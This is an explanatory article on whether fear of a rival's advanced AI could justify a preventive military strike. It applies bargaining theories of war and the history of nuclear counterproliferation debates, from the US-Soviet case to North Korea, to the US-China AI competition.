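# Does fear of a rival's advanced AI justify military force? The question and its nuclear precedent

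## What would it mean to use force against a rival's AI?

A preventive attack is one that a state makes on another to stop a threat that may arise later. States have made or considered such attacks mainly against nuclear programmes. Israel, for instance, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 because it feared that Iraq might one day use it to build a nuclear weapon. Some strategists now apply the same reasoning to artificial intelligence (AI), and others reject it. They disagree about whether a state that nobody has attacked may use force because a rival may soon have much stronger AI.

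A state that used force against a rival's AI would be attacking a country that has not attacked it and may never intend to. It would be acting out of fear of a capability that does not exist yet and whose military value nobody has been able to measure. Most arguments about self-defence start from much stronger evidence of a threat.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

Suppose a country's neighbour has massed tanks on the border, and the country has intercepted orders for them to cross at dawn. If the country bombs the tanks that night, it makes a *preemptive* attack, which means it uses force against an attack it believes to be imminent. Now suppose the neighbour has no tanks and has only begun to build a tank factory that will open in four years. If the country bombs the factory, it makes a *preventive* attack. The neighbour is not attacking and may not have planned to, but the country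 wants to avoid facing a better-armed neighbour later. Preemptive attacks are much easier to justify legally than preventive ones, though lawyers dispute how close an attack must be to count as imminent.

People often confuse "preemptive" with "preventive". When an American think tank discussed strikes on Chinese data centres as a way to stop China from reaching a certain level of AI first, the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times accused it, in *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, of floating a "preemptive strike". By the definitions above, such a strike would be preventive. The confusion matters because "preemptive" suggests that the other side was about to attack, which a preventive attacker cannot show.

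A *casus belli* is an act or situation that a state treats as justifying war, even if no other government accepts it as a justification. *Restraint* means not using force against a rival that has not attacked. A state can still impose sanctions, spy and complain while showing restraint in this sense.

In nuclear policy, *non-proliferation* is the effort to limit the spread of a weapon or technology by treaty, inspection and control of supplies. *Counterproliferation* is the effort to stop the spread of a weapon by coercion, sabotage or force. Counting centrifuges under a treaty is non-proliferation, and bombing them is counterproliferation.

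### What an AI programme consists of

A developer makes a modern AI model by running an enormous calculation, called training, on specialised chips. The chips sit in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity. People in the field call the chips and data centres together *compute*. Training produces files containing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The developer then runs the finished model on more chips. Researchers design the whole process and keep improving it.

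Of these parts, the data centres and their power supply are the easiest to find and hit. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. They conclude that rivals can probably see and sabotage one another's projects at present, though this could change. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI, but this judgement does not depend on their wider view. A building that houses that many chips is hard to hide from a satellite, but from above, one used to train a new model looks much like one that serves ordinary business customers.

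On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, providing evidence that such sites are vulnerable. According to News Ghana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026), no country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime before. It also cites researchers who describe such sites as large, fairly fragile and without air defences of their own. In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's damaged centres in the Emirates and Bahrain were still offline. But these were cloud facilities serving a region, so their loss is weak evidence of whether a state with many other sites could keep training models.

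The Gulf strikes also show why a country's AI is an awkward target. Iran wanted to hurt American companies and did so in the UAE and Bahrain. Private firms own most of what people loosely call a country's AI programme, some of it is in third countries, and much of the equipment comes from abroad. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, makes the last point about the United States' main competitor.

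Model files are much harder to destroy. Copies can exist in several places, and an attacker who destroys one cannot know whether it was the last. Some developers also publish their files, and after that no bombing can take the model out of circulation. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced a model called Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the company planned to release it within two weeks as an "open-weight" model, one that any firm or government can run on its own machines.

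The researchers' knowledge is even more widely spread. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists the ways ideas travel from American laboratories to Chinese ones, ranging from stolen secrets to blog posts and conversations at San Francisco house parties. In practice, therefore, an attack on an AI programme is mostly an attack on its compute.

### From export controls to missiles

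States can act against a rival's AI in many ways that involve no explosion. The table below ranks actions from mildest to most violent. The right-hand column gives states' usual practice, which is looser than the law.

| Measure | Effect on the rival's programme | How states usually treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Deny it chips or the machines that make them | As an unfriendly economic policy; they protest and restrict trade in return |
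| Espionage | Reveals its progress; may copy its files or methods | As a crime and a diplomatic offence; they prosecute and expel |
| Cyber sabotage | Disables or corrupts its systems from a distance | Unsettled; much depends on the damage |
| Physical sabotage by agents | Damages equipment on site | As a grave hostile act, though the attacker can often deny it |
| Kinetic attack (missiles, bombs) | Destroys buildings, chips and power supply | As an act of war |

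The United States already uses the first of these measures against China by restricting sales of advanced chips. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue in *Sharper* (2026) that it should also restrict the equipment for making them. They accuse Chinese developers of "adversarial distillation", which means gaining unauthorised access to an American model and using it to transfer its abilities to one's own. Distillation and theft of model files help a state catch up but leave the rival's programme running. A state that wants to stop a rival has to use export controls or the measures in the lower rows of the table.

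Governments disagree most about cyber sabotage. Several, including the United States, hold that a cyber operation can amount to a use of force if its effects resemble those of a physical attack, but in practice they usually act more mildly. In August 2026 US authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers had used against American critical infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said the claim lacked evidence and accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national time service and preparing for large-scale destructive operations. Each government alleged something that sounds like preparation for war, but the US responded with a court order and China with a press conference. Both complaints were more about intrusion and preparation than damage, so they give little guidance on how either government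 would respond if a cyberattack ruined its most important data centre.

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at CNAS, suggests in passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* that cyber sabotage might not bring large-scale retaliation, and he calls kinetic attack the most dangerous option. Hardly anyone disputes the second point. A state might choose not to fight back after a rival bombed its territory, but nobody would doubt that it had grounds for war.

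### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Nobody proposes war over today's chatbots. The argument concerns later systems, and three terms for them recur throughout the debate.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across a wide variety of tasks, a definition close to the wording in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). Barnett and Scher set a higher bar, the vast majority of intellectual tasks, and give the example of a system that could replace any human who works remotely. The difference matters if AGI is to be the trigger for military force, because a rival could meet the first definition years before the second. CNAS also allows that AGI may arrive gradually, without any event outsiders could observe, in which case a government would not know when a rival had reached it.

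*Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article advocating a deterrence strategy for AI, argues that a nation on the verge of having it would present its rivals with a national security emergency. The article bases this on a feedback loop. If AI can do AI research, the first state to have such a system can use it to build a better one. Its lead may then grow, whereas leads in technology usually shrink.

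*Decisive strategic advantage* means power so great that its holder can get its way against all rivals and keep that position. Unlike the first two terms, which describe machines, it describes a relation between states. An argument for force has to show that the rival will build AGI, that AGI will lead to superintelligence, that superintelligence will yield weapons or wealth nobody can match, and that the rival will then use them to threaten the survival of others. Doubt about any step weakens the conclusion. CNAS doubts an early step, arguing that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into power at a reasonable cost, and might fail.

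### Where the United States and China stand

Nearly all of this debate is about the United States and China. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used models' answers to questions from 16 sets of tests to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It then checked when American models had reached the same ability as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

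The same model was only about two months behind on DeepSeek's own tests. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers could not have prepared for, although a US agency is hardly a neutral judge. The gap also varies by subject. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on one mathematics competition, compared with 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but an estimated 32% on a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71%.

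Other estimates of the lag are close to CAISI's. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a low of four months and a high of 14. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, puts the lag at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow so closely behind American ones. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might widen to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

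When Kimi K3 came out in July, Axios declared the American lead gone because the model had beaten the best American ones in a test of front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a web page. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed it well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3%, the smallest on record. That could still be consistent with a lag of several months, because months of progress may raise scores by only a few points on tests where the best models score near the maximum, as in the mathematics competition above.

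A lag of six to nine months is a fair summary for 2026, but only of public test scores for released models. A government weighing an attack would also want to know about unreleased models, military use and compute, where 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. It might also disregard the numbers entirely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that China has kept trailing in evaluations while people in Washington have kept describing it as catching up or about to win, which she attributes more to anxiety than to evidence. A preventive attack by either side would rest on that kind of fear.

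The gap between the two countries is much clearer than how far either is from AGI. Barnett and Scher think AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s, other forecasters put even human-level AI decades away, and CNAS declines to judge and assumes AGI for the sake of analysis. Forecasts this far apart are a poor basis for deciding that time is running out.

### Has any government called a rival's AI progress a cause for war?

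Apparently no government has made such a declaration. None has surfaced in English-language coverage, but there could be statements in other languages or secret doctrine.

The nearest official statement comes from China. After reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military access to American companies' AI, the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said China opposes using a lead in AI to "pursue absolute military dominance". TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* reports his remarks, which contain no threat. He objected to how a state might use its lead rather than to the lead itself, and he promised work on international rules through the United Nations.

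Victor Gao, a think tank vice-president who does not speak for the Chinese government, went further at a conference in Malaysia, where he said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance". ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) reports that the remedy he proposed was Chinese open-source AI, although the sentence reads like a warning of war when taken alone.

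Iran is the only state that has both threatened AI companies and attacked their property. In the spring of 2026, its Revolutionary Guards named 18 firms as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and the Emirati AI company G42. They said American technology firms were helping to find and track people for assassination. Iran was already at war and accused the companies of taking part, a much older kind of justification than fear of what a rival's AI might become.

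A government might want to keep its threshold for using force vague, so its public silence is weak evidence of what it plans in private. Its conduct is somewhat better evidence. In 2026 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, over the objections of analysts at CNAS, and in May the American and Chinese leaders told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI. A government that already regarded China's progress in AI as grounds for war would be unlikely to allow the chip sales.

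## Why would a state attack now rather than face a stronger rival later?

A state that expects to grow weaker may want to fight while it can still win. This is the usual explanation of preventive war, but it does not show why the two states fail to strike a bargain. The rival is still weak and would probably lose a war today, so it should be willing to make large concessions to avoid one.

### Why war is a puzzle

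War destroys things that both sides want, so both would gain by agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that the standard explanations of war do not adequately address this.

He gives the example of two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split or fight for the whole sum, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player ($50 less the $20 cost). Any split that gives both more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31, is better for both than fighting.

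The two sides need not be equally strong. Suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would inflict losses of *a* on A and *b* on B. War is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both prefer peace if A's share is between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, and such a share always exists as long as fighting causes some loss. A stronger state should get a larger share without having to fight for it. Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that they can divide the prize or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

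A government's expectation of gain therefore does not fully explain a war. A full explanation must also include what kept the two sides from a bargain that both would have preferred. Fearon's two main answers are private information and commitment problems.

*Private information* is what a government knows about its own forces or willingness to fight that its rival does not. Governments have reasons to exaggerate or conceal this information to get better terms. If both players in the $100 example feel certain of victory, each values fighting at $80, and no split can give $80 to both. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could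 not use this knowledge to get concessions from Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work.

A *commitment problem* arises when a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Fearon treats preventive war as an example. A rising state can offer its rival generous terms for years to come, and may even intend to keep them, but once it is much stronger it can demand new ones. The declining state knows this in advance, and knows that no world government will enforce the old terms. A shift in power therefore causes war only if the rising state also cannot bind itself to the terms it offers.

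Preemptive war can have the same cause. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep a truce. He doubts that this distrust has often been enough to cause a war. Even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently thought that striking first was a great advantage, he finds none of them reasoning that this advantage had made peace impossible.

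### How large a shift is large enough?

Real disputes usually mix the two problems. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, separates them by assuming that both states know each other's strength, the cost of war and how power will shift. He shows that they can still fight if the shift is large and rapid. To avoid an attack, the rising state has to give the declining state at least as much as it could get by fighting now. The rising state can hand over what it has today, but the declining state won't believe a promise of more than its rival will want to give once it is strong. If the immediate concessions and the believable future ones are together worth less than fighting now, the declining state attacks.

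The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Powell. A prize is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and the winner of a war gets both. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.7 and one tomorrow with probability 0.1. War reduces its payoff by 0.2. Tomorrow, the rising state sets the terms.

If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.7 chance of winning a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow, and the war costs it 0.2, so it can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2. If it keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most the whole prize today, worth 1. It gets nothing tomorrow, because by then its chance of winning is only 0.1, and the rising state knows that a war costing 0.2 would not be worth fighting. Since 1.2 is more than 1, the declining state attacks now.

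War leaves both states worse off than a binding deal would. If the rising state could commit to handing over 0.3 of tomorrow's prize, the declining state would get 1.3 from peace instead of 1.2 from war. The rising state would keep 0.7, whereas war would bring it only 0.6 minus its own costs. But the rising state can't make that commitment, because nothing will force it to hand over the 0.3 when tomorrow comes.

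The decision is sensitive to the numbers:

| Change to the example | Fighting now | Peace, at best | What the declining state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.0 | Attacks |
| War costs it 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Holds back |
| Its chance of winning falls only to 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Holds back |
| The shift has a probability of 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Could go either way |
| Victory wins only today's prize | 0.5 | 1.0 | Holds back |

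If its chance of winning falls only to 0.5, the state can still threaten a war tomorrow worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so its rival has to offer it that much. Doubt about the shift has a similar effect, because the state can still get 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 tomorrow if the shift never comes. If the shift comes with probability *q*, peace yields 1 + 0.5 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 1.2 only if *q* is above 0.6.

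In the last row, one war no longer settles everything. If the defeated rival rebuilds by tomorrow, the attacker has suffered the losses of a war and still faces the same shift in power a little later. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole theory: it does not explain how fighting solves a commitment problem unless one side wipes out the other.

In Powell's own model, the prize renews itself indefinitely and the declining state makes all the offers, which ought to favour peace. War destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps once, by Δ. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state attacks when Δ × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause a war. If war would destroy half, no jump is enough,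 because a probability cannot rise by more than 100 points.

Compensation can also backfire if it is itself a source of military power, because the state that gives it up becomes weaker and will face further demands. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967. The United States would have the same problem if it gave China advanced chips in exchange for restraint. But Powell finds that a series of small concessions need not end in war. For war to result, a single concession has to shift the odds of victory substantially.

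He also doubts that wars would disappear if states knew more about each other. In the 1930s, Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. As it became clearer that he wanted more than Britain would ever concede, war became more likely. If a government has good reason to fear what a rival would do with advanced AI, learning more about the rival's programme could also make war more likely.

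Powell adds that even without a shift in power, a state might prefer the risks of one war to paying for an armed peace forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or into some form of dictatorship. Powell also shows that a ruling faction may choose war over a bargain that is better for the country if victory would improve its chances of staying in power.

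### Mistaken wars and missed ones

So far we have assumed that the declining state knows roughly what is coming. A government that suspects a secret weapons programme is less certain, so it may attack when there is no threat or wait when there is one. In the example above, it attacks if it puts the probability of the shift above 0.6. Suppose its estimates are right on average. When it puts the probability at 0.7, it attacks, and in three out of ten such cases the shift would never have happened. At 0.5 it waits, and half the time the rival grows strong. If the government demanded more evidence before attacking, it would start fewer mistaken wars but miss more real programmes.

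Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, observe that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment, which a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth. If other states can see the investment perfectly, their threat to attack deters it and there is no war. If they cannot see it, the state may be tempted to build in secret and present them with a finished weapon. Knowing this, they may attack without conclusive evidence that it is building one.

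Neither side can follow a fixed policy in this situation. The rival would always build if the suspicious state never attacked, and would have no reason to build if it always attacked, which would make the attacks pointless. Each side therefore has to be unpredictable, and some attacks hit states that were building nothing. According to a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro call such a mistaken attack "accidental" preventive war and think the Iraq War was an example.

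*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when a state would attack a rival that is developing a nuclear weapon. The state has imperfect information about its rival's progress. It prefers to wait, because an attack brings the losses of war at once while the weapon may be years away. It attacks when the weapon seems nearly ready and it expects to lose more from a nuclear-armed rival's demands than from a war. Both the rival's progress and the state's discovery of it depend partly on chance. If the programme advances unnoticed, the state misses its chance to attack. Bas and Coe prove in an appendix that it then makes the concessions its rival can now demand, and no war follows. The state may also go to war because it wrongly believes that the weapon is close.

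Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* gives the main results of their test of the model on 219 historical cases. In peacetime, the likelihood of a preventive attack was only about 6% even when intelligence estimates put a nuclear weapon less than four years away, and 1.9% when they put it further off. Governments were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack in the nearer cases. These results fit the model, although attacks are so rare that a few more or fewer would substantially change the ratio between the two attack rates.

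Bas and Coe conclude that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. A state that can see how little progress a rival's programme has made will feel safe leaving it alone, which gives the programme a chance to succeed later. This does not contradict Debs and Monteiro's peaceful result, which requires perfect transparency, but it suggests that a small increase in transparency may not make peace more likely.

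Neither model covers deals in much detail. The Duck of Minerva post objects that states can also bargain over the weapons programme itself, and Bas and Coe later developed a theory of when they do. In their theory, a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would follow without one, and it is most likely when a programme has barely begun or is nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will turn down an early deal and keep building.

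### What would be different about AI?

In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney applies Fearon's two answers to the case of superintelligence, which makes him more pessimistic. On private information, he expects outsiders to find it even harder to tell what a data centre is running once developers keep their best models to themselves, though well-placed spies could offset some of this secrecy.

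Delaney thinks the commitment problem is worse. He thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. States keep treaties partly because others can punish violations, and by definition nobody could punish a state with such an advantage. Its rivals would therefore have a self-interested case for war before it gained that advantage. Delaney calls this "pre-emptive" war, but it would be preventive. He thinks the rivals would not mind the superintelligence itself if its owner could guarantee to share the wealth and leave them alone.

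A reader who had looked into the same question replied that the chance of a decisive advantage was below 10%. He doubted that superintelligence could reliably defeat a rival's *second-strike capability*, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, and he expected governments to doubt it too. In the two-period example, he and Delaney disagree about whether AI would cut a rival's chances from 0.7 to 0.1 or to something closer to 0.5, and that difference alone can determine whether there is a war.

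The decision to attack depends on how large a shift governments expect. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that fear of a shift raises the risk of war even if the shift is technically impossible. But they list three things that America's rivals may doubt: that AI can give a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get it, and that it would use it to threaten their survival. A government that thinks each of these is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the probability of all three at only 51%, which would be too low for an attack in the example. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a formal study in which states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, likewise finds that earlier models predict too many wars because in them states know what shifts are coming.

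AI might also speed up the shift. Economic growth usually moves the balance of power over decades. If AI that can do AI research multiplied a small lead, the same shift might take months. That would leave little time to negotiate compensation or see whether the rising state kept its word. It would also leave little time to attack, because a government might still be arguing over the evidence when the shift was complete. Another of Delaney's readers, however, thinks superintelligence will look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses will spread gradually, as those of computers did. If he is right, there would be no obvious moment when waiting became too dangerous.

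Hidden capabilities would make both kinds of mistake more likely. The observer in Bas and Coe's model waits until the weapon seems nearly ready, and intelligence agencies could at least try to estimate how many years a nuclear programme still needed. Nobody can say with similar confidence how far a laboratory is from AGI, or whether AGI would bring a military advantage. The threat that keeps the peace in Debs and Monteiro's model would also have to be much stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because a state that gave up advanced AI would lose a large commercial industry as well as a weapons programme.

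The cost of war between nuclear powers is a strong reason not to attack. In Powell's formula, that cost is the share of everything at stake that an attacker expects war to destroy. If a strike on data centres carried an even chance of a nuclear war that destroyed everything, the expected loss would be half, and no shift in power could make the strike worthwhile. If the chance were one in ten, a shift of just over 11 percentage points would be enough. The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely leaders think a strike is to escalate, and they would be guessing. Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what a state stands to gain or lose, so a government convinced that losing the race would end its independence might accept a risk of nuclear war that it would refuse in any ordinary dispute, as Patell and Guest also suggest.

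Either China or the United States could be tempted to attack. The declining state is the one that expects to lose military power, whether it now leads or trails in AI. China, which trails at present, would be the declining state if the American lead turned into military power. The United States would be the declining state if it built AGI first and then expected China to catch up. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and judge that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-period example suggests why. A state with a monopoly would be at its strongest and might expect to win easily, whereas a state trying to prevent one would have to attack a rival that was already ahead.

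## Why did some states that feared a rival's bomb hold back?

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. According to the theory of shifting power, this was a good moment for a preventive war, but the United States did not start one. It later held back against China and North Korea, and the Soviet Union held back against China. Leaders in all these cases feared the rival's weapon and at least discussed an attack. Fear of retaliation was only one of their reasons for deciding against it.

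### The United States and the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, far sooner than Washington had thought possible, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*. In April 1950, American officials set out a response in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council report for President Truman. They feared that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack. They considered four courses: carrying on as before, retreating into isolation, going to war, and rearming quickly.

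War had supporters. In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned the speech. The National Security Council paper describes two of the arguments then in circulation. One was that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and was holding back its armies only because that suited its purposes. The other was that democracies would never mobilise fully without the crisis of a war. The paper called the second argument powerful in the light of history but still rejected war.

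NSC 68, a US policy paper from 1950, argued against a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. The United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which were unlikely to make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would wreck the countries the United States most wanted to protect. A surprise attack would also repel many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just, so the United States would find it hard to build a stable order after winning. NSC 68 did allow a preemptive attack if a Soviet blow was on its way or about to fall.

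By 1954 both sides had tested hydrogen bombs. That August, President Eisenhower told reporters that preventive war was impossible, though he privately worried about the cost of deterrence. He described preventive war as a quick police action to avoid a cataclysm later, and asked how a war that left several cities in ruins could fit that description (transcript, American Presidency Project). "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said, adding that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954), in New Zealand's The Press, reported his remarks. A public statement is limited evidence of what a president considers in private, but this one made it harder for him to change course.

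The Soviet Union went on to build an arsenal that could destroy the United States. The two countries came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and funded an arms race for four decades, but neither used a nuclear weapon against the other.

### The United States and China, 1961 to 1964

Much more is known about the Chinese case. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified American records to reconstruct the debate over China's nuclear programme. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security assistant, later dismissed the idea of an attack as mere talk, but the records show that he passed Kennedy's instructions to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and that the Pentagon drew up plans for air strikes.

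One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Kennedy believed a nuclear China would endanger the American position in Asia, and intelligence analysts worried that other countries would then want bombs too. But when he began asking for options, nobody in the government had thoroughly analysed what China would do with the weapon.

In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, listed ways to coerce China, including propaganda, a blockade, sabotage by agents from Taiwan, conventional air strikes and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, though hawkish, called overt force unrealistic because China might retaliate, the fighting might spread, and China might not keep a promise made under duress. He thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether force led to escalation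 or to China's quick submission.

Kennedy had hoped for such cooperation since 1961. In July 1963 he sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests, and told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Historians disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Either way, Khrushchev was not interested. He said that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, because those without nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He also had good reason to avoid being caught plotting with Washington against another communist state.

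Taiwan was keener, and in September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed commando raids with American transport. Kennedy, who had approved the disastrous landing by exiles at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown as far as the plant at Baotou without China shooting down their planes. Planning continued anyway. The columnist Stewart Alsop assured the public that a few small explosions would be enough, but the plan the Joint Chiefs finished in December needed so many bombing sorties that they suggested also studying a nuclear attack.

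Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, made the most thorough case against attacking. In 1963 he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American forces could strike China but China could not strike the United States, so he expected China's leaders to remain cautious and to use the bomb mainly to deter an attack on their territory. He did expect the bomb to give China political influence over its neighbours.

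The following April Johnson examined four methods of attack. American bombers would need too many sorties, Taiwan's air force was too weak, and no agents in China could do the work. A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could badly damage a plant but not completely destroy it. He granted that a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb. But the United States might not know where all the sites were, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. China would probably also rebuild underground, so an attack would delay its program by perhaps four or five years.

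The intelligence was even worse than Johnson feared. Analysts assumed China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou was far behind schedule, and Johnson wrote that China might never be able to complete it, but it had begun producing highly enriched uranium in January 1964, three months before he finished his study. In late August the analysts predicted no test before the end of the year, but China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. A raid on Baotou alone, which Johnson thought a sabotage team might manage, would have missed the plant that supplied the uranium.

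By then President Lyndon Johnson had already decided against an unprovoked attack. On 15 September his senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let the test happen than to attack without provocation or allies, and he approved their recommendation the same day. They left open the possibility of acting jointly with the Soviet Union, or of striking the sites if war with China broke out for some other reason. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States, which effectively ended the discussion of joint action. Johnson was also campaigning as the peace candidate, and he wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Burr and Richelson think the election had some effect on him but cannot tell how much.

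Some officials still disagreed, including George Rathjens, who worked on arms control. He argued that Robert Johnson had underestimated the danger, because losing two or three major cities would devastate the United States far more than China. He also thought destroying the Chinese programme would discourage other countries more than Johnson allowed. After the test, a panel of former officials considered an attack but did not recommend it.

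China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and it did not launch the offensive across Asia that Kennedy had feared. President Nixon later concluded that China's nuclear potential called for a new approach to the country rather than an attack. The worry that other countries would also develop nuclear weapons was better founded. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because China had one, and Pakistan followed in 1998.

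### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

Five years after its first nuclear test, China was fighting Soviet troops on their border. Most historians think Chinese forces started the first major clash, in March 1969, which does not fit Khrushchev's prediction of a more restrained China. The Soviet Union feared a hostile neighbour with a huge army and a growing nuclear force. In August it threatened to attack China's nuclear sites.

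It is unclear how close the Soviet Union came to carrying out the threat. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts 1969 as a case in which it seriously considered a strike, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant to act at all. In September the two countries' prime ministers met at Beijing airport, and border talks followed. China already had some nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union risked losing a city if its strike missed a few. It also risked a long land war against a far more populous country. But since the threat may have been a bluff to make China negotiate, it is hard to say whether either risk prevented an attack. The two countries remained hostile for most of the next two decades without fighting a major war.

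### The United States and North Korea, 1994

In the early 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, found irregularities at North Korean plants and asked for special inspections. North Korea then announced it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to build nuclear weapons. American officials feared North Korea would use its reactor at Yongbyon to make plutonium for bombs, and some of them favoured military action. William Perry, the defence secretary, later said they "were prepared to risk a war to stop it" (quoted in Fuhrmann). South Korea, which would probably have had to take part, had considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991.

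Fuhrmann attributes the decision not to attack partly to the losses expected from military action. Seoul, a city of some ten million people, lay within range of North Korean artillery. The United States also had an alternative, which it had lacked with China in 1964. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and outside analysts now estimate that it has several dozen warheads.

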